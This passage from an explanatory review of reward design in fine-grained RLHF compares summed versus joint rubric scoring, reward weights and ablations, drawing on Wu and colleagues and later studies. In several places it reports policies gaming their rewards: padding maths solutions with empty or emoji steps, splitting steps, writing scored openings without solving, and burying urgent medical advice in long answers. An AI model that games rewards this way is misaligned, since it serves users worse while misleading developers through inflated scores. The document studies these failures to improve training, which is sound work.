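A reward model's current contribution can also be a poor guide to how much it affects training, because training responds to differences between answers. On the test questions, the relevance model labelled 51.3% of the starting policy's sub-sentences clean, and the factuality model labelled 74.9% of its sentences clean. At those rates, an answer with ten sub-sentences and four sentences would get only 0.08 from relevance and about 1.0 from factuality. Correcting one irrelevant sub-sentence adds 0.6, because its unweighted score rises from −1 to +1, and correcting one false sentence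 adds 1.0. If every error were corrected, the relevance contribution would rise by 2.9 and the factuality contribution by only 1.0.

The formula also affects answer length. An extra segment changes the expected reward from one reward model by *w* × (2*p* − 1), where *p* is now the probability that the reward model classifies this segment as clean. Adding a segment therefore raises the expected reward when *p* is above 0.5. At the starting policy's rates, another typical sentence adds about 0.25 to the expected factuality reward, while another typical sub-sentence adds less than 0.01 to the expected relevance reward.

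Irrelevant text can increase the total reward. A true but irrelevant sentence without a comma gets +0.5 for factuality and −0.3 for relevance, a net gain of 0.2 before the KL penalty. If a comma splits the same sentence into two irrelevant sub-sentences, it gets the −0.3 twice, for a net loss of 0.1. Raising the weight on relevance reduces the reward for such additions, and Wu and colleagues got shorter answers when they raised it.

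The scores' zero point also matters here. If a clean segment scored 0 and a faulty one −2, the difference would still be 2, but an extra segment could never increase the reward. With scores of +2 and 0, an extra segment could never reduce it.

### When policies add segments to collect reward

Adding scores together can train a model to pad its answers. Researchers who train models to solve mathematics problems often use *process reward models*, which score each step of a worked solution. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined a reward for a correct final answer with the sum of these step scores. Because the step scores ranged from 0 to 1, even a meaningless step increased the sum. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model began to fill its solutions with empty steps, some only a single word or an emoji. One solution received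 a total reward of 146.42.

The model solved 24.9% of problems in the MATH benchmark before training and 30.6% after training on final answers alone. With the step scores added, its accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each step score and sets any positive result to zero, so good steps get zero and poor ones get a negative reward. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. It leaves out the final step, which the reward for the final answer covers. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total equals the first step's score, however many steps follow. For the same reason, sentence-level toxicity rewards don't depend on the number of sentences. Together, the remedies prevented the damage in this test and raised accuracy to 31.4%, less than one point above training on final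 answers alone.

If clipping were used for question answering, segments without errors would earn nothing, so a very short answer would be the safest way to avoid factual and relevance penalties. Only the completeness reward would favour saying more. Mathematics training includes a reward for the correct final answer to prevent this.

Dividing by the number of steps does not solve the problem either. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) based 40% of a reward on the share of steps judged correct and 60% on an overall verdict. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. If nine out of ten steps are correct, splitting those nine into 19 raises the share from 90% to 95% without fixing the error. Another version of the reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, and the policy learned to put its whole solution into a single step.

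Rahman and colleagues got their best result by using the step verdicts to choose which tokens to train on. GRPO normally gives every token in a response the same advantage. They kept a positive advantage only for steps judged correct and a negative one only for steps judged incorrect, and set the rest to zero. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 44.0%, compared with 41.1% when they used only the overall verdict. This method still needed a penalty on steps to stop the policy from adding too many.

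A solution can also be scored by its worst step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, point out that a sum of step rewards can keep growing as steps are added, whereas the minimum stays within the range of a single score. Like Wu and colleagues, they put each reward on the last token of its segment. A policy trained on the sum learned to write high-scoring introductory thinking steps without solving the problem. With the minimum, extra good steps cannot make up for a bad one. The policy trained this way performed about as well as one trained on final answers, in roughly 30% as many training steps.

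*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that policies trained on dense rewards still often repeat early steps that earn partial credit. Its method subtracts a penalty when the reward model detects circular reasoning.

Wu and colleagues had some protection against such runaway growth. They limited answers to 200 tokens, and their relevance model treats repetition as an error, so repeated text should lose reward. But this penalty depends on the relevance model being accurate and having a high enough weight to offset the factuality reward for the same text.

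### Choosing the default weights

Wu and colleagues chose their default weights by fixing the factuality weight at 0.5 and trying relevance and completeness weights between 0 and 0.5. They chose 0.3 for both because all three rewards then rose during training.

Fixing one weight does not restrict the search much, because only the proportions among the weights and β matter, and the search also covered β values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The upper limit of 0.5 is more restrictive because it kept the weights for relevance and completeness from exceeding the weight for factuality, even though completeness counts only once per answer.

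The selection criterion is also fairly weak. Several combinations of weights might make all three rewards rise, and the criterion does not identify which of them people would find most useful. Because it relies on the reward models' own scores, it also cannot distinguish better answers from text that exploits a reward model's mistakes.

A search like this needs far more compute with each added reward model. Trying every combination of two weights in steps of 0.1 would take 36 training runs, or about 540 hours on two GPUs at 15 hours per run. A fourth reward model would raise that to 216 runs. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes fixed weights as the usual practice but adjusts the weights during training, and reports better trade-offs in fewer training steps than with fixed weights.

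## Does training on separate error types beat training on one overall preference?

Wu and colleagues compared training on their three reward models with ordinary preference-based RLHF. Training on the three reward models led to more complete answers with fewer errors, but people did not clearly prefer those answers overall. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of separating the error types. Later studies test some of these changes separately. In recent work on rubrics, a single judge that weighs all the criteria together sometimes provides a better reward than a sum of separate scores.

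### The original comparison

Both policies started from the T5-large model trained on 1,000 human-written answers. One received the three rewards at their default weights, and the other received a single overall preference reward at the end of each answer. The same group of annotators gave feedback on about 2,800 questions for both. As a further baseline, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large on human-written answers to all 3,853 training questions. They averaged the automatic scores over three runs.

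| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| All human-written answers | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Overall preference reward | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Three reward models | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 |

The relevance and factuality columns give the share of segments that the reward models classified as free of errors. The completeness column gives the completeness reward model's average score, and ROUGE measures how much wording an answer shares with a human-written one.

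Preference-based training achieved about half of the fine-grained policy's gain in factuality and four-fifths of its gain in completeness, but it reduced relevance by 3.1 percentage points. Training with the three reward models prevented that fall but did not raise relevance above its starting level.

These scores are biased towards the fine-grained policy because the reward models that trained it also graded it. It may have learned to exploit those models' mistakes, whereas the other policy was trained without those models. The two policies differ by only 0.09 points on ROUGE, which neither was rewarded for.

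The human evaluation is more informative. Annotators assessed answers to 200 randomly chosen test questions and found fewer factual errors and fewer relevance errors in the fine-grained policy's answers than in the preference-trained policy's. They also found more relevance errors after preference-based training than before it, which agrees with the automatic scores. They then compared answers in pairs. The last column of this table was calculated for this report from the paper's published percentages.

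| Fine-grained policy compared with | Judged on | Better | Equal | Worse | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained policy | Completeness | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| Preference-trained policy | Overall quality | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% | 29% |
| Starting policy | Completeness | 23.0% | 65.5% | 11.5% | 0.8% |
| Policy trained on all human-written answers | Completeness | 22.0% | 61.0% | 17.0% | 31% |

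The calculation is a sign test, which leaves out ties and calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven in either direction. On completeness, the fine-grained policy beat the preference-trained one on 39 questions and lost on 19, a split that would rarely occur by chance. On overall quality, it won on 61 and lost on 49, which chance could easily explain. Chance could also explain its lead in completeness over the policy trained on all the human-written answers.

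The two policies may still differ in overall quality despite the weak result, because a test with 110 decided comparisons would usually miss a true preference of 55% to 45%. The test also treats the questions as independent and gives little evidence of how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training. In this sample, the fine-grained policy did at least as well on overall quality without training on it, even though the preference-trained policy had learned to improve it from the same annotators' judgements.

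The comparison still cannot show what caused the difference in results, because the two policies differed in the kind of human feedback, the number of reward models, the accuracy of those models and how often rewards arrived. Wu and colleagues would have needed to train more policies to separate these effects, such as one that received the same three scores as a single total at the end of each output.

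### The effect of denser rewards

The detoxification experiment did isolate the effect of reward density. Toxicity was 0.081 with a reward after each sentence and 0.130 with a single reward at the end. Wu and colleagues also tested two methods that steer a model's word choice as it writes. The better one, DExperts, reached a toxicity of 0.136, so training with a single final reward barely improved on it in toxicity, though it produced more fluent text. Perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for another language model to predict, was 22.8 for DExperts and 11.8 for the single reward. With a reward per sentence it was 9.8, close to the original model's 9.6. Density alone can therefore make a large difference, and it may explain some of the advantage in question answering.

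In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested reward density with several scores at once. They took a Llama 2 7B model that had learned from ChatGPT's answers and trained it further to answer questions with citations. Automatic checks scored whether an answer contained the key facts, whether the cited passages supported each sentence, and whether each citation was useful. They weighted all three scores equally.

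In the fine-grained version, the policy received each score at the end of the answer, sentence or citation it concerned. In the version that Huang and colleagues call "holistic", it received the sum of those scores at the last token. This sum does not measure people's overall preferences. The experiment therefore tests the effect of reward timing and leaves open whether training on separate error types beats training on one overall preference.

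With reinforcement learning, the fine-grained version did better on nine of ten measures across three sets of questions, but its average lead was only about 1.1 percentage points. The lead grew to about 2.9 points with rejection sampling, in which the model writes several candidates and learns from the best. The fine-grained version of this method compared partial answers after every sentence, while the other version compared 16 finished answers. Some of the larger lead may therefore come from a better search for good answers.

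The checks behind these measures had also supplied the training rewards. A somewhat more independent test used ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions that the model had not trained on. Fine-grained reinforcement learning raised the share of sentences with supporting citations from 51.3% to 56.2%, while training on the single total raised it to 53.6%. Factual precision, which no reward measured directly, barely changed despite the better citations. It was 83.5% before training, 83.9% after fine-grained training and 83.8% after training on the single total.

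### Testing a stronger preference model

Wu and colleagues' preference model was so inaccurate that a better one might have changed the result. In *ALaRM*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the same questions, starting policy and three error-type reward models, but took their overall reward from UltraRM-13B, a much larger preference model. They combined it with only the factuality reward, because they had found that this was the one of the three that most often agreed with UltraRM about which of two answers was better.

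Lai and colleagues trained one policy on the overall reward, one on factuality and one on the sum of the two. They trained a fourth on a *conditioned reward*, which added the factuality reward to the overall reward only if the overall score reached a set level. About 30% of the starting policy's answers reached that level. GPT-3.5-turbo compared the policies' answers in pairs, and the researchers counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two answers. The results are averages over three runs.

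| Training reward | Overall score | Factuality | Tokens per answer | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall only | 0.608 | 0.736 | 87.8 | 43.1% |
| Factuality only | 0.538 | 0.752 | 116.8 | 53.4% |
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 0.738 | 98.5 | 49.4% |
| Conditioned reward | 0.617 | 0.752 | 97.6 | 54.1% |

GPT-3.5-turbo chose the weighted sum over the overall reward alone in 55.8% of the pairs it decided, though this varied by 6.3 points across runs. The conditioned reward beat the overall reward alone more clearly, winning 59.1% of decided pairs with a variation of 1.9 points. The policy trained on factuality alone won 50.8% of its direct comparisons with the conditioned reward.

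The two measures of overall quality also disagree. UltraRM scored the overall-only policy's answer higher than the factuality-only policy's in 55.9% of pairs, while GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the factuality-only policy's answer in 55.9%. UltraRM's scores are biased because it was the reward model used to train the overall-only policy, but GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards.

Factuality hardly improved. The same starting policy had scored 0.749 in Wu and colleagues' test, and the best policies here reached 0.752. The two papers average the scores differently, so the comparison is approximate. Still, adding the factuality reward to the overall reward raised the factuality score by just 0.002.

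Lai and colleagues repeated the experiment on translation from Spanish to English, with a grammar checker in place of the factuality model. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge, the policy trained on the overall reward alone narrowly beat the one trained on the sum, by 51.3% to 48.7%. The conditioned reward again had the highest average win rate, 51.7%, but its lead was small. Adding a separate score to a good overall reward can therefore help very little.

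### Adding up criteria or judging them together

More recent studies usually replace trained reward models with a language model judge and a rubric, often with different criteria for each question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and a formula takes the weighted average:

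$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the criterion's weight. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge receives the whole rubric, balances the criteria itself, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

The weighted average lets an answer make up for a serious omission by meeting less important criteria. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, so meeting one important and one optional criterion could offset missing an essential one.

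Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Joint scoring did best overall. They considered the weighted sum easier to interpret and control but brittle, and thought its weights could be hard to tune.

Giving the judge criteria helped even when it returned only one score. On HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the policy scored 23.9% when its judge had neither criteria nor a reference answer, and 31.7% when the judge had only a reference answer. When the judge gave one score for all the criteria together, the policy scored 32.0% if the model that wrote the criteria had not seen a reference answer, and 35.9% if it had. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the information in the reference answer. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional did not lower the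 score, which in that test was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried the same four general criteria for every question: correctness, completeness, concision and practical usefulness. These worked less well than criteria written for each question, because general criteria miss what a particular question requires. Wu and colleagues' three error types are general too, although their factuality and completeness models can use passages about the question.

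In theory, scoring criteria separately can make the overall score more accurate. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that a judge's errors partly cancel if they are independent. If a judge made equally large, independent errors on nine equally weighted criteria, the error in the average would typically be a third as large as the error on one criterion. Errors shared across criteria, such as those caused by a preference for long answers, would not cancel.

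*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that a joint verdict also hides differences on individual criteria. Suppose a judge compares two answers on *K* equally important criteria, and the answers differ on only one. That difference affects the joint verdict only 1/*K* as much as it would affect a separate verdict on that criterion, and the joint verdict carries roughly 1/*K*² as much information about it. With ten criteria, that is about a hundredth as much. This is a reason to measure criteria separately, but it does not show that adding up the separate scores gives the policy a good objective.

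### When the sum rewards worse answers

Rewarding a model for the sum of its scores on separate criteria can produce longer answers that do worse once scores are adjusted for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model trained for 200 steps with each kind of reward. On HealthBench Hard, it scored 56.2 with summed criteria and 50.5 with joint scoring. But its answers were about twice as long with summed criteria, and after adjustment for length it scored only 3.8, against 31.9 with joint scoring. On HealthBench Professional, the sum also led before the adjustment (68.3 to 64.1) and trailed after it (44.6 to 53.5). One possible explanation is that a sum rewards every extra criterion an answer meets, whereas a joint judge may stop raising its score once the answer is good enough. The developers chose joint scoring.

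A length adjustment sets in advance how much to penalise long answers, so it cannot show whether the extra text made them less useful. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests usefulness more directly. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions using the same criteria but different ways of combining them. A separate judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the answers on coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* measured how well they met HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training criteria. *Appropriateness* used criteria from practising clinicians that the policy had not trained on, such as whether an answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

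| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate scores | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| One joint score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups of criteria that count only if all are met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Sum of separate scores, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |

Training on the sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in the text. Joint scoring improved both coverage and appropriateness compared with the sum, but appropriateness remained well below that of the untrained model.

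A lower length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the damage. A better explanation is that meeting an easy criterion raises the summed reward as much as meeting a difficult one of equal weight. To test the incentives without training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, similar in size to the change of about one point from a paraphrase with the same meaning.

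*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had earlier found a similar reversal, in which judges with the rubric preferred the trained model and judges without it preferred the untrained one. It attributed this to rubrics that left out important faults. Both explanations can be partly right. Joint scoring recovered 10.7 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost when scores were summed, so how the scores are combined accounts for a substantial part of the loss. Missing criteria could account for much of the rest, since even a joint judge mostly looks for what the rubric mentions.

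Medicine was also the worst case. In dialogue, joint scoring again beat the sum in all three runs. In science, joint scoring recovered at most 3.2 points of an 11.2-point loss, perhaps because the criteria required whole derivations and were hard to judge all at once. In creative and other writing tasks, the summed reward raised appropriateness by 16.0 points, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not establish why. All these results come from models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and automated judges scored the answers, so physicians might rate the medical ones differently.

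Policies can also exploit a checklist by writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. This sometimes happened in early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), which favours separate requirements over a single reward model.

Adding up scores for separate criteria can misrank answers even before a policy learns to exploit the sum. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored each criterion by how much more likely the judge was to say yes than no, on a logarithmic scale. They then measured how much this score rose when an answer actually met the criterion. Across criteria, the rise averaged 22 points, with a standard deviation of 9.3. At equal weights, a criterion one standard deviation above average would influence the sum about two and a half times as much as one the same distance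 below.

When Fan and colleagues corrected this imbalance by rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same average effect, the share of answer groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. One reason is that rescaling also magnifies the noise on criteria that are difficult for the judge. Reducing the scores to yes-or-no verdicts lowered the share to 31.4%, because simple counts produce many ties. Explicit aggregation in *Rubrics as Rewards* uses such verdicts, which may be one reason joint scoring did better there.

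The choice of formula may matter much less for grading finished answers than for training, where the policy changes its answers to score higher under the formula. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the verdicts on individual criteria fixed, varied only how they were weighted and grouped, and found no consistent improvement over a flat total.

The medical results do not apply directly to Wu and colleagues' method. The medical rubrics had no criterion that penalised burying the main advice under unrequested material, whereas Wu and colleagues' relevance model gives some protection against such padding. But their method still adds the rewards together, so a policy can offset a false sentence with several true ones.

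## What changes when the weights are changed or a reward model is removed?

In a weighted sum, the weights set the rate at which a policy can trade one reward for another. Wu and colleagues tested this by training three question-answering policies with relevance weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, keeping the factuality weight at 0.5 and the completeness weight at 0.3. They named the policies "short", "medium" and "long" after the length of their answers. Medium is the default policy from the main comparison.

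| Setting | Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 48.99 | 75 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 | 99 |
| Long | 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 48.72 | 110 |

The scores are averages over three training runs, measured on the test questions. Wu and colleagues give no unit for length, but it is probably tokens, because another of their policies averaged 179, and 179 words would exceed the 200-token limit.

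Doubling the relevance weight from 0.2 (the long setting) to 0.4 (the short setting) raised relevance by 21 percentage points and shortened the answers by nearly a third, but lowered factuality by 10 points and completeness by 0.47. The short setting's factuality was only about one point above the starting policy's, and its answers were less complete than the starting policy's. The long setting improved factuality and completeness most but left relevance 9 points below the starting policy's.

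ROUGE is a partly independent measure because no policy received it as a reward. The version used here, RougeLSum, finds the longest series of words that an answer shares with a human-written one in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the human answer is "Meighen succeeded Borden in July 1920" and the model writes "Borden retired and Meighen succeeded him in 1920", the shared series is "Meighen succeeded in 1920". Its four words are four of the model's eight (the *precision*) and four of the human's six (the *recall*). ROUGE combines precision and recall into one score, here 57 out of 100.

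Padding lowers precision and omissions lower recall, so ROUGE scores are highest for answers with about as much detail as the human ones. Medium scored highest, but only by about one point. In 2023 the researchers also tried ChatGPT with a single example as guidance, and it scored just 40.92. They found its answers mostly concise and factual, but it left out the background that the human writers had included. A high ROUGE score therefore depends partly on giving about as much background as those writers did.

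One test question is when the French joined the American Revolution on the colonists' side. The short policy's 65-word answer describes France's secret shipments of supplies from 1775, the treaty of alliance in 1778, and the help that Spain and the Dutch Republic sent later. The medium policy's answer includes all this and adds that Britain declared war on France on 17 March 1778, four days after learning that France had recognised the United States. The long policy's answer also names the two treaties France had signed.

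Almost every word of the three answers comes from the passages, and even the short answer includes a sentence about Spain and the Dutch that the question did not call for. The long answer adds 15 words to the medium one. These words contain no comma or full stop, so they create no new segment for the relevance or factuality model to score. Unless they change the score of the segment they lengthen, any extra reward for them must come from the completeness model.

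### Training without one of the reward models

Wu and colleagues also trained three policies, each without one of the reward models, which is the same as giving that model a weight of zero. They evaluated these policies on the development questions, where ROUGE scores are lower than on the test questions, so the figures below can be compared only with one another.

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length |
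|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 43.13 | 97 |
| All three reward models | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.29 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.61 | 94 |

The researchers illustrate the differences with a question about the cost of raising the Costa Concordia, a cruise ship that ran aground off Italy in 2012. The passages do not give that cost, only a total of about $2 billion for the whole disaster, including compensation, refloating, towing and scrapping. The policy trained with all three reward models introduces the ship, describes the accident in a sentence, and reports the $2 billion with a list of what it covers.

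Without the relevance model, the answer is about twice as long. It follows the salvage from when the ship was righted in 2013 to when scrapping ended in 2017, and gives the total cost twice. Policies trained without the relevance model copied so much from the passages that their answers averaged close to the 200-token limit.

Without the factuality model, the policy answers in a single sentence that raising the ship cost an estimated $2 billion. The answer is direct and relevant but wrong, because the figure covers much more than raising the ship. Wu and colleagues observed that this policy tended to answer without using the passages and made up a lot. Its factuality score was almost 10 points below that of the starting policy. Completeness also fell, although it was still rewarded, probably because the more frequent relevance rewards outweighed the completeness reward.

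Without the completeness model, the answer omits the accident. It opens with the ship's class and delivery date, which it gives as 29 May 2009. In the passages, that is the delivery date of a sister ship, the Costa Pacifica. The policy copied the sentence almost word for word but applied it to the wrong ship, so copying does not guarantee accuracy.

Removing any one of the reward models lowered ROUGE and that model's own score, which fits Wu and colleagues' summary that removing any of them degrades performance. But each removal also raised at least one of the other scores. The policy trained without the completeness model beat the starting policy on all three reward model scores, including completeness. At these weights, the completeness reward was the least necessary, probably because the factuality reward already encouraged the policy to take material from the passages.

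In the first experiment, factuality rose each time the researchers lowered the relevance weight, but without the relevance reward it was 5 points lower than with all three rewards. Wu and colleagues do not explain this odd result. The very long answers produced without this reward may contain more garbled text, like the repeated words in the Costa Concordia example. The factuality model may also be less reliable on such answers, since its training data contained almost no irrelevant sentences.

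Removing a relevance reward does not always have a visible effect. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced FactGRPO, which rewards a model for making claims that web searches support. It also rewards relevance, based on whether a language model judge prefers the new response to the original model's. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the relevance reward. Its biographies averaged 25.4 claims with the reward and 25.6 without it, and the long-form scores differed by less than two points.

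In Amatya and colleagues' experiment, the relevance reward contributed only about 0.03 to an average total of about 0.3, so it gave the policy little training signal. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, relevance could add or subtract 0.3 at every sub-sentence. Amatya and colleagues also used only about a tenth of the published amount of training, and the average reward hardly rose during the run without the relevance term. When training has so little effect, removing any part of the reward is unlikely to make a measurable difference.

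### The rewards during training

Wu and colleagues tracked the three rewards on the development questions during training. To plot them on one scale, they subtracted each reward's mean and divided by its standard deviation. The curves therefore show when each reward rose or fell, but not whether one reward changed more than another.

Factuality rose throughout. Relevance rose quickly over the first 250 training steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and later recovered. All three levelled off towards the end.

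A plausible reason for this order is that cutting text is easier to learn than choosing what to add. A policy that drops a sub-sentence judged irrelevant immediately avoids a penalty of 0.3. Finding useful sentences in the passages takes more training, and when the policy learns to do so, some of what it adds is judged irrelevant. By the end of training, relevance had fallen back to 0.516, close to its starting value of 0.514, while factuality had risen from 0.735 to 0.825 and completeness from 0.065 to 0.266.

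The balance between the rewards therefore depends on both the reward weights and when training stops. Wu and colleagues kept the version of each policy with the highest total reward on held-out questions. With the same reward weights, a version saved after 250 steps would probably have given more relevant but less complete answers.

### Why relevance competes with completeness and factuality

Wu and colleagues compare relevance to precision and completeness to recall. Precision here is the share of an answer's content that the reader needs, which is different from factual precision. Recall is the share of the needed content that the answer contains. Suppose the reader needs four pieces of information. An answer that gives two of them and nothing else has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. If it adds four more pieces, only one of which is needed, recall rises to 75% and precision falls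 to 50%.

Relevance and completeness need not conflict, since replacing an unneeded piece of information with a needed one raises both. But the policy then has to distinguish useful background from useless background, and the relevance model used to train it often misclassifies background. If the policy cannot make that distinction, it can raise completeness only by including more of both kinds. A more accurate relevance model might therefore weaken the trade-off.

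All these policies seem to produce similar amounts of relevant text and differ mainly in how much other text they add. Multiplying the average answer length by the relevance score gives a rough estimate of how much text the relevance model accepted, if accepted and rejected sub-sentences are about equally long. The estimate is 48 tokens for the short setting, 51 for medium and 47 for long. It is about 45 for the policy trained without the relevance model, although that policy's answers averaged 179 tokens.

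The same estimate for factuality gives about 18 tokens of text judged false in the short and medium settings and 15 in the long one. The factuality score rose by 5.6 points from short to medium, apparently because more correct sentences diluted the errors rather than because the policy removed any. The amount of false text seems to shrink only in the long setting.

Copying background sentences from the passages is an especially good way to earn reward from the factuality model. Most factual errors were in direct answers, so background sentences carry little risk, and the factuality model's trouble with paraphrases may have made copying even safer. Copied sentences also tend to be long and detailed, which adds to completeness.

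As shown earlier, an extra segment changes the expected reward by *w* × (2*p* − 1), where *p* is the probability that the reward model labels it error-free. At the long setting's average rates, extra text therefore lowers the relevance reward slightly and raises the factuality reward by much more. An extra sub-sentence changes the relevance reward by 0.2 × (2 × 0.425 − 1), or −0.03, and an extra sentence changes the factuality reward by 0.5 × (2 × 0.860 − 1), or +0.36.

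However, these averages include the direct answer, which is more relevant than added background. The estimates for the short and medium settings imply that the relevance model accepted only about 12% of the text that the medium setting added, while the factuality model accepted about 99%. At those rates, one more sentence would change the combined reward as follows, ignoring completeness and the KL penalty.

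| Relevance weight | Sentence with one sub-sentence | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.19 | −0.12 | −0.42 |
| 0.3 | +0.26 | +0.03 | −0.19 |
| 0.2 | +0.34 | +0.19 | +0.03 |

A sentence with a single comma loses reward at a weight of 0.4, roughly breaks even at 0.3 and gains at 0.2. This would explain why small changes to one weight had a large effect on length. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over whole answers to estimate the rates for added text, but it matches the direction of the results.

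### How much control the weights give

The experiment is good evidence that the relevance weight affects the model's output. Relevance, factuality, completeness and length each moved steadily in one direction across the three settings, and the changes were large. The experiment is much weaker evidence that developers can use weights to get the behaviour they choose.

Wu and colleagues reported results for changing only the relevance weight, at three values, so the balance between factuality and completeness stays the same throughout. Because the proportions among the weights and β determine the result, lowering the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.2 is equivalent to raising the other two weights and β by half. Raising the relevance weight makes answers shorter but increases the rate of factual errors, so none of the three settings gives answers that are both shorter and more accurate. Each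 new setting needs its own training run unless some other method avoids it.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, varied the weights in pairs, using the same three reward models and a T5-large policy. They mainly studied blending trained policies to avoid retraining, but for comparison they also trained a separate policy for each choice of weights. They scored each method for controllability, with a score of 1 if the results follow the order of the weights. The separately trained policies scored 1.00 when trading off relevance against factuality or completeness, but only 0.33 when trading off factuality against completeness.

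That would make sense if both rewards favour longer answers copied from the passages, because moving weight from one to the other would then change little. But the result is based on very few trained policies. Xie and colleagues could test the blended policies at many more settings, and these scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on the same pair. Factuality and completeness may therefore be separable, at least as measured by the same reward models used in training.

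The only check on individual questions is by Wu and colleagues themselves, who read the answers to 30 random questions. For 24 of them, the answers fitted the general pattern, in which the short policy gives more relevant but less factual and less complete answers, and the long policy gives the most factual and complete ones. With a sample this small, the true share of questions that fit the pattern could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

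A simple reward or penalty for length might achieve much of the same change. Wu and colleagues did not compare their settings with one, so the experiment cannot show how much the relevance model contributes beyond making answers shorter. There is reason to expect the relevance model to do better, because a length penalty could not distinguish a direct answer from background.

Wu and colleagues suggest on their project page that different weights could serve users who want concise answers and users who want detailed ones, but they did not test this with users. People who want short answers probably still want accurate ones, but the short setting had the lowest factuality score of the three.

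## Do the same trade-offs appear in current training for factual accuracy?

The same trade-offs still appear, and factuality now conflicts with completeness more than it did in 2023. Wu and colleagues' policies had passages to copy from, so extra text was usually correct. Much current work trains models to answer from memory, so each additional claim adds a risk of error. Relevance still conflicts with both, because a policy can raise its score by adding true but irrelevant statements.

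### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Reinforcement learning may have made reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, less accurate about facts. This training has mostly used mathematics and code, where software can check the result. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested two reasoning models on six sets of questions that need long factual answers. Web evidence supported 44.7% of the claims made by DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without this kind of reasoning. For QwQ-32B and its counterpart Qwen-2.5-32B, the figures were 38.3% and 51.4%.

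The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to reason about facts. Their reward has three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(\text{answer beats the reference})$$

*T* is the number of checkable claims in the answer, and *F* is the number that web evidence supports, so the first term is close to factual precision. The second term rewards detail, but its logarithm makes each further claim add less. The third adds μ if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer. An output that does not separate its reasoning from its answer in the required format gets a reward of −1 instead.

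These terms correspond roughly to factuality, completeness and relevance. The match is loose for completeness, because *F* counts every supported claim, whether or not the reader needs it. There is no full list of the facts that belong in an answer to an open question, so the reward cannot measure what is missing. The judge is the untrained Llama model, which writes its own answer and compares the two on general quality as well as relevance.

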